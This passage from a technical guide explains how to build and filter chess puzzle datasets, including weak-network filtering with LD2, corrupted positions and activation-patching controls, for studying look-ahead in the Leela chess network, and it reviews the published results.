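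- the gap between the first and last evaluations, |V_T − V_0|
- the area under |V_T − V_t| over the whole search
- the critical point, the earliest t at which |V_T − V_t| falls below a small threshold

To choose among such measures, Feng and colleagues collected 125 examples, 60 of them counter-intuitive. They scored each measure by average precision, which is higher when a measure ranks the counter-intuitive examples ahead of the others. The plain gap in Stockfish's evaluation of the top move scored only 0.38, below the 0.43 for having a unique solution. The best single measure, at 0.74, was the depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it ends up choosing.

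The final score combines this depth with a penalty for captures. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write it as

r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × m/9

where d is the critical depth, up to 50, and m is the value of any piece that the best move captures (1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen). A position counts as counter-intuitive if r is above 0.1. For a move that captures nothing, Stockfish must therefore need a depth of at least 7 to find it. If the move takes a rook the minimum rises to 10, and if it takes a queen, to 13.

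Only 2.1% of Lichess puzzles pass both this test and the uniqueness check, but if that share holds for the whole database, it would give more than 130,000 puzzles. The score is therefore useful as a filter even for someone who doesn't generate positions. Its correlation with Lichess ratings is 0.34, so it overlaps only partly with human difficulty. However, Feng and colleagues chose their examples to match what people find surprising, and Stockfish's search depth can't be converted into the number of moves Leela must look ahead. A weak network more directly tests which cues another network could have used.

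Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed the test from 0.22% to 2.5%, but some passed in unwanted ways. In some positions, the defender could give a series of meaningless checks, which made the position harder for the engine without making the idea deeper. At one stage the generator produced boards that looked different but had identical solutions. Counting these as separate puzzles would greatly overstate the evidence. Feng and colleagues added filters that compare both the boards and the solutions. The experts in their study rated the automatically selected puzzles 2.28 for realism and the Lichess puzzles 2.53.

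Selkee and colleagues have released a generator that anyone can run and that gives more control over the result, letting the user specify themes, part of the board and the best move. In one example, they fixed a bishop sacrifice on h7 against a castled king, and the model completed the board in three ways. Each solution began with the same move but continued differently, so sets like this would be valuable for look-ahead experiments. After reinforcement learning, 42% of the model's positions had a unique solution and the requested themes. Only 0.23% were both unique and counter-intuitive, so a million attempts would give about 2,300 hard puzzles.

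### Overlap with the training data

If a puzzle position appeared in a network's training data, the network may have memorized the answer. The likelihood of this overlap depends on where both the puzzles and the training games come from. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, with Stockfish's evaluations as the targets, and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Although the games and puzzles came from the same site, only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data. The figure for positions from ordinary test games was 14.7%, mostly because players repeat popular openings.

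The 1.33% covers only the starting position of each puzzle. If the player in the original game found the solution, later positions in the line could be in the training data even if the starting position had been removed. The count also leaves out near copies, such as the same attack with one irrelevant pawn on a different square. For networks trained on Lichess games, including Maia, a good precaution is to use the game link in each record to discard every puzzle whose game was in the training data.

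Leela's case is different because its training games come from self-play, not Lichess. A puzzle position can therefore be in the training data only by coincidence, which becomes unlikely once a game has left the opening. A repeated position would be a more serious problem than one in an ordinary game record, because Leela's training data include search results and would already contain an answer found by search. The data are openly licensed, so a researcher could look for exact matches.

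Removing exact matches would not remove familiar patterns. Over millions of self-play games, a network can meet the same kind of mating attack many times without seeing the same board twice. The low overlap that Ruoss and colleagues found is therefore evidence against memorized positions, but multi-move patterns remain a possible explanation. Self-play may also contain fewer of the crude blunders that precede Lichess puzzles, so some puzzle positions may be unusual for Leela. The positions that Selkee and colleagues generated differ from the nearest Lichess puzzle by about 11 board elements on average, but they can still contain familiar tactics.

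### Matching the source to the claim

Lichess puzzles are the best source for a first experiment on whether a network represents and uses one future line. The other sources are more useful for testing whether a result holds beyond those puzzles.

| Source | What it guarantees | What it over-represents | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess puzzles | A recorded line and, apart from some mates in one, a single good move on each of the player's turns | Positions just after a blunder, mostly from amateur games; checkmates and short tactics | That the network represents and uses future moves of one line |
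| Composed problems | A solution the composer intended, which may not be the only winning move | Surprising first moves and unnatural positions | That look-ahead extends to less familiar positions, after a new uniqueness check |
| Engine test positions | Difficulty for at least some strong engines | Very long plans and fortresses | Where the network's ability ends; rarely how it finds a correct move |
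| Positions mined by a rule | Whatever the rule checks | Whatever the rule and its engine settings favour | Any of the three claims, including comparison of lines if the rule records two |
| Generated puzzles | Only the engine checks that the user applies afterwards | Repeated tactics and positions that exploit the checks | That the network uses future moves, with the 1st move held constant |

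## Filter out what a weaker network can solve

Lichess puzzles come with a known line and, on nearly all of the player's turns, a single good move, but many of them are easy. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept only those of their 900,000 puzzles that T82, the Leela network they wanted to study, could solve and a weaker network could not. The weaker network was Little Demon 2 (LD2), a convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters. T82 has about 280 times as many.

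### The three conditions

The filter uses only the probabilities that the two networks give to the moves of the recorded line. To test a later move, a program plays the moves that lead up to it and runs the network on the new position. The paper gives these thresholds:

| Condition | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LD2 misses the player's moves | At most 10% on each | Remove puzzles that simple cues can solve |
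| Leela finds the player's moves | At least 50% on each | Make sure Leela prefers the recorded line |
| LD2 expects the opponent's reply | At least 50% on the 2nd move | Make the 3rd move predictable |

The first condition covers every move the player has to make, so LD2 must miss the 3rd move as well as the 1st. In the running example, LD2 must miss the knight sacrifice on g6 and then, with the knight gone, the rook's immediate checkmate on h4. The filter can discard a puzzle even when LD2 gets it wrong. If LD2 gave the right move a 30% probability and another move 40%, the filter would discard the puzzle because LD2 had still picked up some cue in the right move's favour.

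The second condition guarantees that the recorded move is Leela's first choice on each of the player's turns. Combined with the first condition, it also guarantees that Leela's odds for the right move are at least nine times LD2's, because a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 10% means odds of 1/9. In log odds, the gap is at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

Requiring Leela to succeed on the 3rd move rules out puzzles where it would start correctly and then go wrong. Success on that move does not show that Leela computed it in advance, because the first two moves are on the board by then. The requirement also removes all the puzzles that Leela fails, including some worth studying separately.

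The third condition is meant to ensure that the line is forced. In the running example, taking the knight is Black's only legal move, so any network gives it 100%. In other positions, LD2's confidence is a rough substitute for checking that no other reply is as good. LD2 may assign high confidence to one defence when another is also good, or low confidence to the only defence that works. A more direct test could use an engine and require a minimum gap between the best and second-best defences, as Lichess does on the player's turns.

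Using LD2 for this test also selects replies that are obvious. Jenner and colleagues found that the 2nd move's squares matter much less to Leela's choice than the target square of the 3rd move. One explanation they offer is that the reply is usually obvious in their dataset. Studying how Leela represents the opponent's moves would require puzzles in which the reply is forced but LD2 misses it. The condition also covers only the opponent's first reply, so in lines of five or more moves, the 5th move is unpredictable if the second reply is one of several good ones.

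On the player's turns, the filter relies on Lichess's check that only one move works. This seems safe for most purposes. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests image and video generators on Lichess puzzles, another move was equally good in only 0.2% of first positions and 0.7% of later ones.

### Four invented puzzles

The puzzles below are invented, and each has a three-move line that starts with a sacrifice.

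| Puzzle | LD2, 1st move | LD2, reply | LD2, 3rd move | Leela, 1st move | Leela, 3rd move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 85% | 6% | 78% | 96% | Kept |
| B | 4% | 80% | 35% | 83% | 97% | Discarded: 3rd move too easy |
| C | 2% | 91% | 5% | 31% | 88% | Discarded: Leela misses the 1st move |
| D | 4% | 42% | 7% | 74% | 90% | Discarded: reply not forced |

In puzzle B, LD2 gives the sacrifice little probability but gives the follow-up 35%, so part of the solution can be found from simple cues. In puzzle C, Leela ranks a safer first move above the sacrifice, although it would find the follow-up after the sacrifice.

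In puzzle D, Black can take the sacrificed piece with a pawn or a bishop, and LD2 splits its probability between the two captures. White wins either way, but the winning third move depends on which capture Black chooses, and the record contains only one of these winning moves.

### The yield and two accounts of the thresholds

About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) passed the filter. Jenner and colleagues attribute most of the loss to puzzles that LD2 could solve. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles, about 5% more. A slightly different version of the network or the puzzle file could explain the difference. Lichess now has 5.4 million puzzles with at least three moves. At the same 2.5% rate, the filter would keep about 135,000 of them.

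Published accounts of the thresholds differ. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz reused the puzzles from Jenner and colleagues and described stricter limits for the first move and the reply, but no limits for LD2 on the player's later moves. Cruz also built a set of seven-move puzzles with looser limits, because few such puzzles were available.

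| | Jenner and colleagues' paper | Cruz's account of the same set | Cruz's seven-move set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD2 on the 1st move | At most 10% | Under 5% | Up to 20% |
| LD2 on the player's later moves | At most 10% | No limit given | No limit given |
| LD2 on the reply | At least 50% | Over 70% | No limit |
| Leela | At least 50% on each of the player's moves | At least 50% on the first three moves | At least 50% on the first three moves |
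| Puzzles | 22,500 | About 22,000 | About 2,200 |

The two accounts allow different puzzles. Puzzle B passes under Cruz's account because only the first move has to be hard for LD2. A puzzle where LD2 gives 8% to the first move and 60% to the reply passes under the paper's thresholds but fails under Cruz's.

Jenner also gave the 5% figure in an online discussion, and Cruz's implementation is heavily based on the code Jenner and colleagues published. That code therefore probably uses 5% and 70%, whatever the paper's appendix says. According to the code's repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, make_puzzles.py builds the set. Anyone who rebuilds the set should report the values in the script they ran.

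The files released with the code include LD2 and both the filtered and unfiltered puzzles, so a researcher can also check the filter directly by running LD2 on the filtered set. Depending on the thresholds used, the highest probability for a first move should be just under 5% or 10%, and the lowest for a reply just above 70% or 50%. If LD2 gives some of the third moves far more than 10%, the script tested only the first move.

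In the seven-move set, the rule for Leela covers moves only up to the 3rd, so Leela might go wrong on the 5th or 7th. If patching the 7th move's square has no effect, one possible reason is that Leela never favoured that part of the line. Extra conditions can also leave few puzzles, even from a very large source. For a set with two competing lines, Cruz kept the 5% and 70% limits and added requirements for the second line. Only about 600 of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

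### What LD2's failure can mean

Jenner describes studying Leela on these puzzles as studying one "behavior", outperforming the smaller model. This accurately describes what the filter selects for. The filter would select for look-ahead alone only if look-ahead were Leela's only advantage over LD2.

LD2 also has far fewer parameters in which to store patterns, so it may miss an attack that a larger network recognizes at once. Its convolutional architecture may limit it too. A typical convolutional layer combines each square's information with its neighbours', so information about a bishop on a1 needs seven layers to reach h8, while attention in T82 can connect the two squares in one. LD2 might therefore miss a simple threat along a long diagonal, and the puzzle would pass the filter without requiring any look-ahead. Comparing how far the solution's pieces move in the kept and discarded puzzles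 could reveal this.

How much the filter helps depends on how often LD2 fails for such reasons. Let s be the share of Leela's solved puzzles in which it uses look-ahead. Let a be the share of those puzzles that LD2 misses, and b the share of the other solved puzzles that LD2 misses. Among the puzzles that LD2 misses, the share in which Leela uses look-ahead is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose that Leela uses look-ahead in 10% of the puzzles it solves, and that LD2 misses 80% of those. If LD2 misses only 5% of the others, keeping only the puzzles LD2 misses raises the share that use look-ahead from 10% to 64%. If LD2 misses 20% of the others, the share rises only to 31%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of the two miss rates matters in any such filter. A very weak network can also miss many puzzles that Leela solves without look-ahead, so the weakest available network isn't necessarily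 the best choice.

Even a good filter cannot replace an intervention. Look-ahead may require a large network with long training and good connections between distant squares. LD2 might therefore lack look-ahead because it is small, and comparing right and wrong answers can't separate the effect of look-ahead from the effect of size.

### The complaint about adversarial selection

One critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed problems, each with a single winning move, and doubted that the network calculates. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half. In reply, Jenner suggested that many of the problems were too hard for Leela to understand, and that it had often found a natural-looking first move by luck. The filter was meant to exclude such cases. A weak network like LD2 will often find a natural-looking move too, so luck is a less likely explanation when Leela finds a move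 that LD2 barely considers.

Jenner also predicted that on the composed problems, LD2 would give a non-trivial probability to the correct first moves, and Leela would be less confident than on the filtered puzzles. Leela would also get later moves wrong fairly often after a correct first move. Anyone with both sets could test these predictions without looking inside the network.

The critic had considered filtering with a weaker model but expected the objection that the experimenter had picked puzzles small networks are bad at, then shown that bigger networks are bad at them too. The concern is reasonable for a study meant to show that a network lacks an ability. If networks share weaknesses, a larger network will tend to fail the puzzles a small one fails, and will look worse than it is.

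Jenner and colleagues make the opposite claim and keep only puzzles that the larger network solves, so shared weaknesses can't produce their result. But this selection leaves open how common look-ahead is in ordinary play. Jenner reports, on anecdotal evidence, that the mechanisms they found are much rarer in random positions, and considers it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues call even unfiltered puzzles "adversarial by construction" because the winning move so often conflicts with cautious play.

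Jenner and colleagues decided to filter with a weak network only after ordinary puzzles had given noisy results. They chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results. The filter uses only move probabilities, so it cannot directly select puzzles where a particular square matters inside Leela. Still, trying several datasets and keeping the one with the clearest effects can exaggerate those effects. A new study could fix its thresholds in advance and report results for the unfiltered puzzles and for a few stricter and looser cutoffs.

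### Other measures of difficulty

Human ratings are the simplest alternative, and the best one for studying what people find hard. Jenner and colleagues point out that a weak network also works in domains where nobody has rated the inputs. For chess, a model can estimate missing ratings. Björkqvist predicts a puzzle's rating from its starting position and solution, using a modified Maia-2, hand-made features, and features from engines such as Leela and Stockfish. Such estimates could cover generated or newly mined puzzles, but they are partly based on Leela, so they are not an independent measure of difficulty for a study of Leela.

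The search measure developed by Feng and colleagues selects a similar share of Lichess puzzles, 2.1%, but probably quite different ones. LD2 misses the knight sacrifice on g6, but the sacrifice leads to checkmate on the 3rd move, so Stockfish should find it well before the required depth of 7, and the search measure would exclude the puzzle. A short line with a strange first move can be hard for a network that evaluates the position without searching, but easy for a program that tries every move.

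Solution length is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle's first move is. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, the video model solved 92.2% of puzzles with one player move, 49.4% with two, 25.8% with three and 12.3% with four or more. But its accuracy on the first move was almost the same for three player moves (57.4%) as for four or more (57.1%). The longer puzzles were harder mainly because the model had more chances to go wrong. Requiring Leela to find every move will therefore tend to remove long lines, even when Leela finds their first moves as easily as those of shorter lines.

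The same experiments give some support for testing every move. The image model solved 38.3% of whole puzzles, compared with the 33.1% expected if its successes on different moves were independent, so difficulty tends to persist through a puzzle. If LD2 behaves similarly, many puzzles with a hard first move also have a hard follow-up, and keeping only puzzles where LD2 misses both moves removes fewer puzzles than it would if LD2's failures were independent.

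Researchers can also keep the method and change the weak network. The Leela project has published networks of many sizes and architectures, and many training checkpoints, according to the blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024). An unfinished tutorial, lczerolens' *Automated Interpretability*, loads a strong and a weak Leela network that share the size label 256x19. If two networks have the same architecture and size, those factors can't explain why one solves a puzzle that the other misses.

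A truncated version of T82 can also serve as the weaker player. Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's preferred move after each layer by switching off the later layers. In their tournament, T82 was rated 993 when read out after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 2268 as a full network. A researcher could therefore keep the puzzles that T82 fails to solve when read out at an early layer.

| Weak network | What it shares with T82 | What its failure could still mean |
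|---|---|---|
| LD2 | Little beyond the task | Few parameters, limited reach, few patterns or no look-ahead |
| A small transformer | Attention, with direct links across the board | Few parameters, few patterns or no look-ahead |
| An early checkpoint of T82 | Size and architecture | Too little training, which could affect patterns or look-ahead |
| An intermediate layer of T82 | The trained parameters up to that layer | Too few steps of computation |

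The last option can bias studies of where computation happens. If a puzzle enters the set because layers up to the eleventh fail to solve it, the later layers will look important. An early checkpoint or a small transformer avoids this problem because it is a separate network.

Requiring several weak networks to fail would reduce the influence of any one network's blind spots, especially if the networks have different designs. A researcher could also grade puzzles by difficulty by recording which networks solve each one, in a series from weak to strong. If Leela relies more on look-ahead in harder positions, patching the 3rd move's target square should have larger effects on harder puzzles. A steady increase with difficulty would be more convincing than a difference between puzzles above and below a single arbitrary cutoff.

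### Why lines with a shared target square survive

The filter also raises the share of puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square, from 47% to 83%. It removes a larger fraction of the puzzles in which those squares differ.

| First two target squares | Before filtering | After filtering | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 423,000 | 18,700 | 4.4% |
| Different | 477,000 | 3,800 | 0.8% |

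A line with a shared target square is therefore about 5.5 times as likely to survive. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially hard for LD2, which would explain why the first condition keeps so many of them. The third condition may also contribute. When a player puts a piece where the opponent can take it, the capture is often the obvious reply, so LD2 is likely to give it a high probability. The filter favors lines like this, where LD2 gives the sacrifice a low probability and the reply a high one.

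Applying the conditions one at a time to the unfiltered puzzles would show how much each contributes. If the share rises mainly at the third condition, an engine could check the reply instead of LD2, which might keep more forced lines with quiet replies. The analysis should count sacrifices separately, because a shared target square may also come from an even exchange. Sandmann and colleagues count a sacrifice when the player's material balance falls below its starting value at some point in the line.

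The imbalance affects any average over the dataset, since Jenner and colleagues found stronger effects in puzzles where the squares coincide. If patching reduced the log odds by an average of 2.0 in those puzzles and 0.8 in the others, the average would be about 1.8 over the filtered set but about 1.4 with the original proportions. A researcher can restore those proportions by keeping all 3,800 puzzles with different squares and drawing about 3,400 at random from the rest. The resulting set of about 7,200 would still contain only puzzles that LD2 misses and Leela solves.

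## Make a minimally altered version of each position

The filtered set contains puzzles that Leela solves and LD2 misses, but it doesn't show what information Leela uses to solve them. Activation patching can test that, but each puzzle needs an altered copy in which the winning first move fails. Jenner and colleagues call this copy the "corrupted" position.

### What the change has to do

The second position is a small edit of the first, so most of the board stays the same. If it came from an unrelated game instead, nearly every square would have different activations, and patching almost any of them could damage Leela's choice. That would show only that the network depends on correct information about the board, which is true of any way of choosing a move.

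A stripped-down, invented version of the running example shows how the choice of edit affects what patching can detect. White has a king on b2, a rook on d4 and a knight on f4. Black has a king on h8, a rook on g8 and pawns on g7 and h7. The knight goes to g6, the h7 pawn has to take it, and the rook gives checkmate on h4. Each of these changes spoils the sacrifice:

- A black pawn on h6 blocks the rook's attack along the h-file.
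- Moving the black rook from g8 to e8 lets the king escape to g8.
- A black pawn on f7 can take the knight instead, which leaves the h7 pawn in front of the king.

With the pawn on h6, Black's reply is the same as in the original puzzle, so the two positions may contain the same information about the reply, and patching can't show whether Leela uses it. With the pawn on f7, the possible replies differ, so patching could detect their effect. Jenner and colleagues found that the 2nd move's squares matter little. This may be partly because few of their changes affected the reply, which would have given patching little chance of showing that the reply matters.

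### How the algorithm chooses a change

Jenner and colleagues generate candidates automatically. Each candidate differs from the puzzle by one edit:

- add a pawn of either color on an empty square
- remove any pawn
- move any other piece to any empty square

They left out other edits, such as moving pawns, to keep the search manageable and because these three almost always produced a suitable candidate. In the stripped-down position, there are 285 ways to move one of the five pieces to one of the 57 empty squares, but only 86 ways to add a pawn and two to remove one.

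The program then discards illegal positions, such as those where Black is already in check on White's turn. Moving the white knight straight to g6 would create such a position. A typical puzzle has a few hundred candidates left.

Before fine-tuning Leela to work without the game's history, the team tried replacing the history in the original network's input with zeros, repeated positions or an invented history. This usually made little difference, but in some positions the output changed a lot for unclear reasons, which could have obscured the effects of an edit.

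Each remaining candidate has to pass three filters:

1. Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%. Otherwise the change has not spoiled the solution, and there is no reason to expect an effect from patching.
2. LD2's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. Larger falls often came from obvious changes, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the move's target square.
3. Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing rises by no more than 0.1. A larger rise often meant that another move had become extremely good, such as capturing a queen.

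In the filtered puzzles, Leela starts with a probability of at least 50% for the right move. The first filter therefore requires the move's log odds to fall by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, which is 11 times the fall that the second filter allows for LD2. If LD2 starts at 6%, its log odds are ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.75. They may fall to −2.95, a probability of about 5%, or rise by any amount.

The second filter also ensures that the original move is still legal, because an illegal move has zero probability, so its log odds are negative infinity. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* lists legality as a separate condition. It also describes the altered position as slightly worse for the player, although Jenner and colleagues' rule allows it to be slightly better.

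Several candidates may pass all three filters. The program picks the one that changes LD2's probabilities least across all moves, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(i) be LD2's probability for move i in the original position, Q(i) its probability in the altered one, and M(i) their average. The divergence is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/M(i))

where a term with zero probability in front counts as zero. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no move in common. An edit can make some moves legal and others illegal, so a move may have zero probability in only one of the positions. The simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares P directly with Q, can then be infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because M(i) is positive whenever either probability is.

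Jenner and colleagues set these filters, like the puzzle thresholds, by hand and without tuning them on interpretability results. They call the cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary".

### One position through every filter

The table applies the filters to five changes in the stripped-down position. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Leela, knight to g6 | LD2, knight to g6 | Leela, win minus loss | Result |
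|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 6% | 0.82 | Original puzzle |
| Black pawn added on a7 | 83% | 6% | 0.80 | Discarded: the sacrifice still works |
| Black pawn added on f7 | 2% | 2% | −0.05 | Discarded: LD2's log odds fall too far |
| Black rook moved to a5 | 4% | 5.5% | 0.99 | Discarded: the position is much better for White |
| Black rook moved to e8 | 7% | 8% | 0.04 | Passes |
| Black pawn added on h6 | 3% | 5% | 0.02 | Passes |

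The pawn on f7 lowers LD2's log odds by 1.14, far more than 0.2. With the black rook on a5, nothing defends the back rank, so White's rook can give checkmate immediately on d8. Leela's preference for the sacrifice falls because White has a better move.

To choose between the last two candidates, suppose that LD2 gives all its probability to three moves.

| White's move | Original | Pawn on h6 | Rook on e8 |
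|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Knight to e6 | 34% | 35% | 12% |
| Rook to d7 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Divergence from original | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.035 |

The black rook on e8 could capture a knight on e6, so LD2 largely abandons that move. The pawn on h6 has almost no effect on LD2's choices, so the program selects it.

### Taking a fork apart

The algorithm looks for a subtle change without specifying which part of the tactic it should spoil. A researcher who knows the parts can design the changes by hand. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this for forks in Maia-3, a Maia network that takes the rating it should imitate as an input. Each fork attacks the enemy king and queen, and the edited boards separate the two attacks:

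| | Queen attacked | Queen not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| King attacked | Fork | Check only |
| King not attacked | Queen attack only | Attack on two other pieces |

To remove the check, Litman's program moves the enemy king to the nearest square where it is safe and the other target is still under attack. The resulting position must be legal, and the opponent must not be able to capture the forking piece. An earlier version also required that the king not defend the square where the knight lands, and that the knight's move not uncover a check from another piece. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman describes that version as difficult to implement.

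Litman does not copy activations from one board to another. Instead, the study switches off attention heads on each board and compares how much the move's logit changes. Having all four versions also makes it possible to test whether the network treats a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. For any measurement, such as the move's logit, the interaction is

fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

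If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two attacks simply add up.

The earlier version created the check-only boards by deleting the queen. This made the knight's check checkmate in the example position, and the knight move was still Maia-3's top-ranked move in 172 of 500 positions. Such boards can help show how the network responds to checks, but they would be poor altered positions for patching. The original move still works on many of them, so they would probably fail Jenner and colleagues' first filter.

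Changing only the targets of a knight fork cannot show whether an attention head responds to forks or to knight moves, because every edited board still involves a knight move. Switching off one head lowered the logits of knight forks by an average of 2.78, far more than switching off any other head in the same layer, so it at first looked like a fork detector. The follow-up, *Fork around and find out part 3*, tested 250 pawn forks and found that switching off the head raised their logits by an average of only 0.10. The head responded to knight moves, not to forks in general.

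Hand-designed changes are easier to interpret, but they need separate rules for each tactic. For a large and varied set of puzzles, a researcher could generate the changes automatically, then classify them by playing the original first move on the altered board and having an engine find the best reply. The change affects the second move if the recorded reply is no longer good, while the line fails later if that reply is still best.

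### One change for two lines

Testing whether a network compares two lines is harder. If a change to the position spoils only one line, patching can shift probability to the other line's first move even if the network evaluates the lines separately.

Cruz therefore required a single change to the position to pass the filters for both lines. After the change, both first moves must still be legal and must be much less likely under Leela, while LD2's probabilities for them must hardly change. This requirement favors pairs of lines that depend on the same detail, such as the king having no escape square.

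Another option is to make three altered versions, one that spoils the first line, one that spoils the second and one that spoils both. In Filan's *38.3* (2024), an interview about the look-ahead study, Jenner describes a similar informal test on a few specially prepared positions with two ways to start a mating sequence. When the team intervened in the network to disrupt one of the first moves, its evaluation of the position stayed high. Disrupting both lowered the evaluation by more than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if the network treats either mate as enough to win. The team did not turn this into a full experiment, partly because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

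### How altered positions can go wrong

A random edit can produce a board that would hardly ever occur in a game, and Leela may play badly on it. The first filter checks Leela's probability for the original move, not whether the move has stopped working, so a strange position could pass because Leela assigns too little probability to a sacrifice that still wins. When Cruz tested Leela on handcrafted boards with two different ways to force checkmate, it sometimes chose neither, even on relatively simple boards. Cruz found no such positions among the four million Lichess puzzles and suggested that Leela may not have encountered them in training.

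A researcher could run Stockfish on each altered position to check whether the original move fails, and report results separately for added pawns, removed pawns and moved pieces. If the effects come mostly from moved pieces, for example, one possible cause is that moving them made the positions look unnatural.

A change can also create a new best move that is good enough to distort the results. The third filter catches only some of these cases because the difference between Leela's winning and losing probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the difference starts above 0.9, it cannot rise by more than 0.1. In the worked example, the black rook's move to a5 raised the difference from 0.82 to 0.99. The same change would have passed if the difference had started at 0.95. Puzzles usually start from winning positions, so this filter may often have no effect.

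New best moves are easiest to see in the last layer. Cruz noticed that patching squares outside the recorded line often had a larger effect there, usually because of the destination square of Leela's preferred first move in the altered position. Patching that square can raise the new move's logit without changing the correct move's logit, and this lowers the correct move's log odds. For example, if the correct move has a probability of 80% and patching raises the new move from almost zero until the two are equal, each then has about 44%, and the correct move's log odds have fallen by 1.6.

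Reporting the correct move's logit alongside its log odds would reveal this problem. The value head provides another check, and in the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues also measured how patching changes the log odds of winning. If an altered position lets White win in a different way, patching from it may greatly reduce the probability of the original move but should affect the probability of winning much less.

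The edit may also change a square under study, for example by adding a white pawn on h4, where the rook has to land. The published filters do not exclude such edits, which show up as a large effect at the 3rd move's target square in the earliest layers, before much information has moved between squares. A researcher can avoid them by rejecting any edit on a target square of the recorded line. When the edit moves a piece, this check has to cover both the square it leaves and the square it lands on. The analysis should also exclude both squares from any average over unrelated squares, or that average will be too high in the early layers.

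Finally, LD2 helps select both the puzzles and the changes, so its weaknesses affect both. If it often misses threats from distant pieces, the selected changes will tend to involve such threats, and attention heads that connect distant squares may look unusually important. LD2 also gives the correct first move little probability even before the change. If it gives the knight sacrifice a low probability only because a pawn can take the knight, adding a pawn on h6 should not lower that probability further, so the lack of a large drop is poor evidence that the change is subtle.

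To check for this bias, a researcher could measure how far the edits are from the squares of the recorded line, then use a different weak network, such as a small transformer, to choose new edits for the same puzzles. If the effects at the 3rd move's target square persist, LD2's particular weaknesses are less likely to explain them. It would also help to keep several altered versions of each puzzle, because Jenner told Filan that some filtered puzzles show no effect at all, and testing a second version would help show whether the first was the cause.

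## Test the set with controls: the results on Leela's puzzles

Jenner and colleagues used the filtered puzzles, and an altered copy of each, to test Leela for look-ahead. Almost any interference with a network makes it play worse, so a fall in log odds is weak evidence of look-ahead by itself. Each of their experiments therefore has a control, such as the same kind of interference in a place where look-ahead gives no reason to expect a large effect.

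### Patching the 3rd move's target square

The program patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. In the running example, the largest effect in an early layer comes from h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it comes from h4, where the rook will give checkmate. In the late layers it comes from g6, where the knight lands and where the policy head reads information about the knight move.

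The averages over the whole set follow the same order. At layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. For a move that starts at a probability of 50%, the first reduction lowers it to 13% and the second to 37%.

The "other squares" exclude the 3rd move's target square, as well as the altered square and the 1st move's target square, which should both have large effects whether or not Leela looks ahead. That normally leaves 61 squares. For each puzzle, the program measured all 61 and kept the largest effect. This makes the control demanding, because the puzzle's recorded line fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance, whatever its effect. A plain average would be a weaker control. If only one of the 61 squares mattered in a puzzle, with an effect of 0.55, the average would be just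 0.009.

The control rules out the explanation that damage to any square would have done as much harm. It also counts against the explanations that Leela only records the king's exposure on the king's square, or that information about the edit simply spreads to nearby squares. In the running example, the 61 squares include the black king's square, the rook's starting square and the squares next to h6, and under either explanation one of these should matter about as much as h4.

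This test was possible because the dataset included both a recorded line and an altered position. The experimenters used the line to choose which square to single out, and the altered position to obtain activations that differed in a detail the solution depends on.

### One attention weight in head L12H12

After layer 12, the 1st move's target square matters most, so the important information must have moved there from the 3rd move's target square. To find out how, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

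This head often had a large weight for carrying information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In 29.8% of the puzzles, it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, it would fall on this pair in about 0.02% of puzzles.

Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, even though it removed at least 63/64 of the head's attention. Each square's attention weights add up to 1, so the total across all 64 squares is 64, and the single weight can be at most 1. The smaller effect of the control rules out the explanation that any damage to L12H12 would hurt because the head is generally important.

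The experiment needed puzzles in which both squares were known and different. If the rook also landed on g6, the weight would connect g6 to itself, and cutting it could not show that information had moved between squares.

In most puzzles, cutting the connection had an effect smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads carry information in the same direction. Sandmann and colleagues found one, L13H3, that partly backs up L12H12 in puzzles the network gets wrong.

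The control also doesn't rule out that cutting any single strong connection in the head would be as harmful, because it compares one strong weight with thousands of mostly weak ones. Sandmann and colleagues tested this possibility in the failed puzzles by cutting the head's strongest other connection, which did much less damage.

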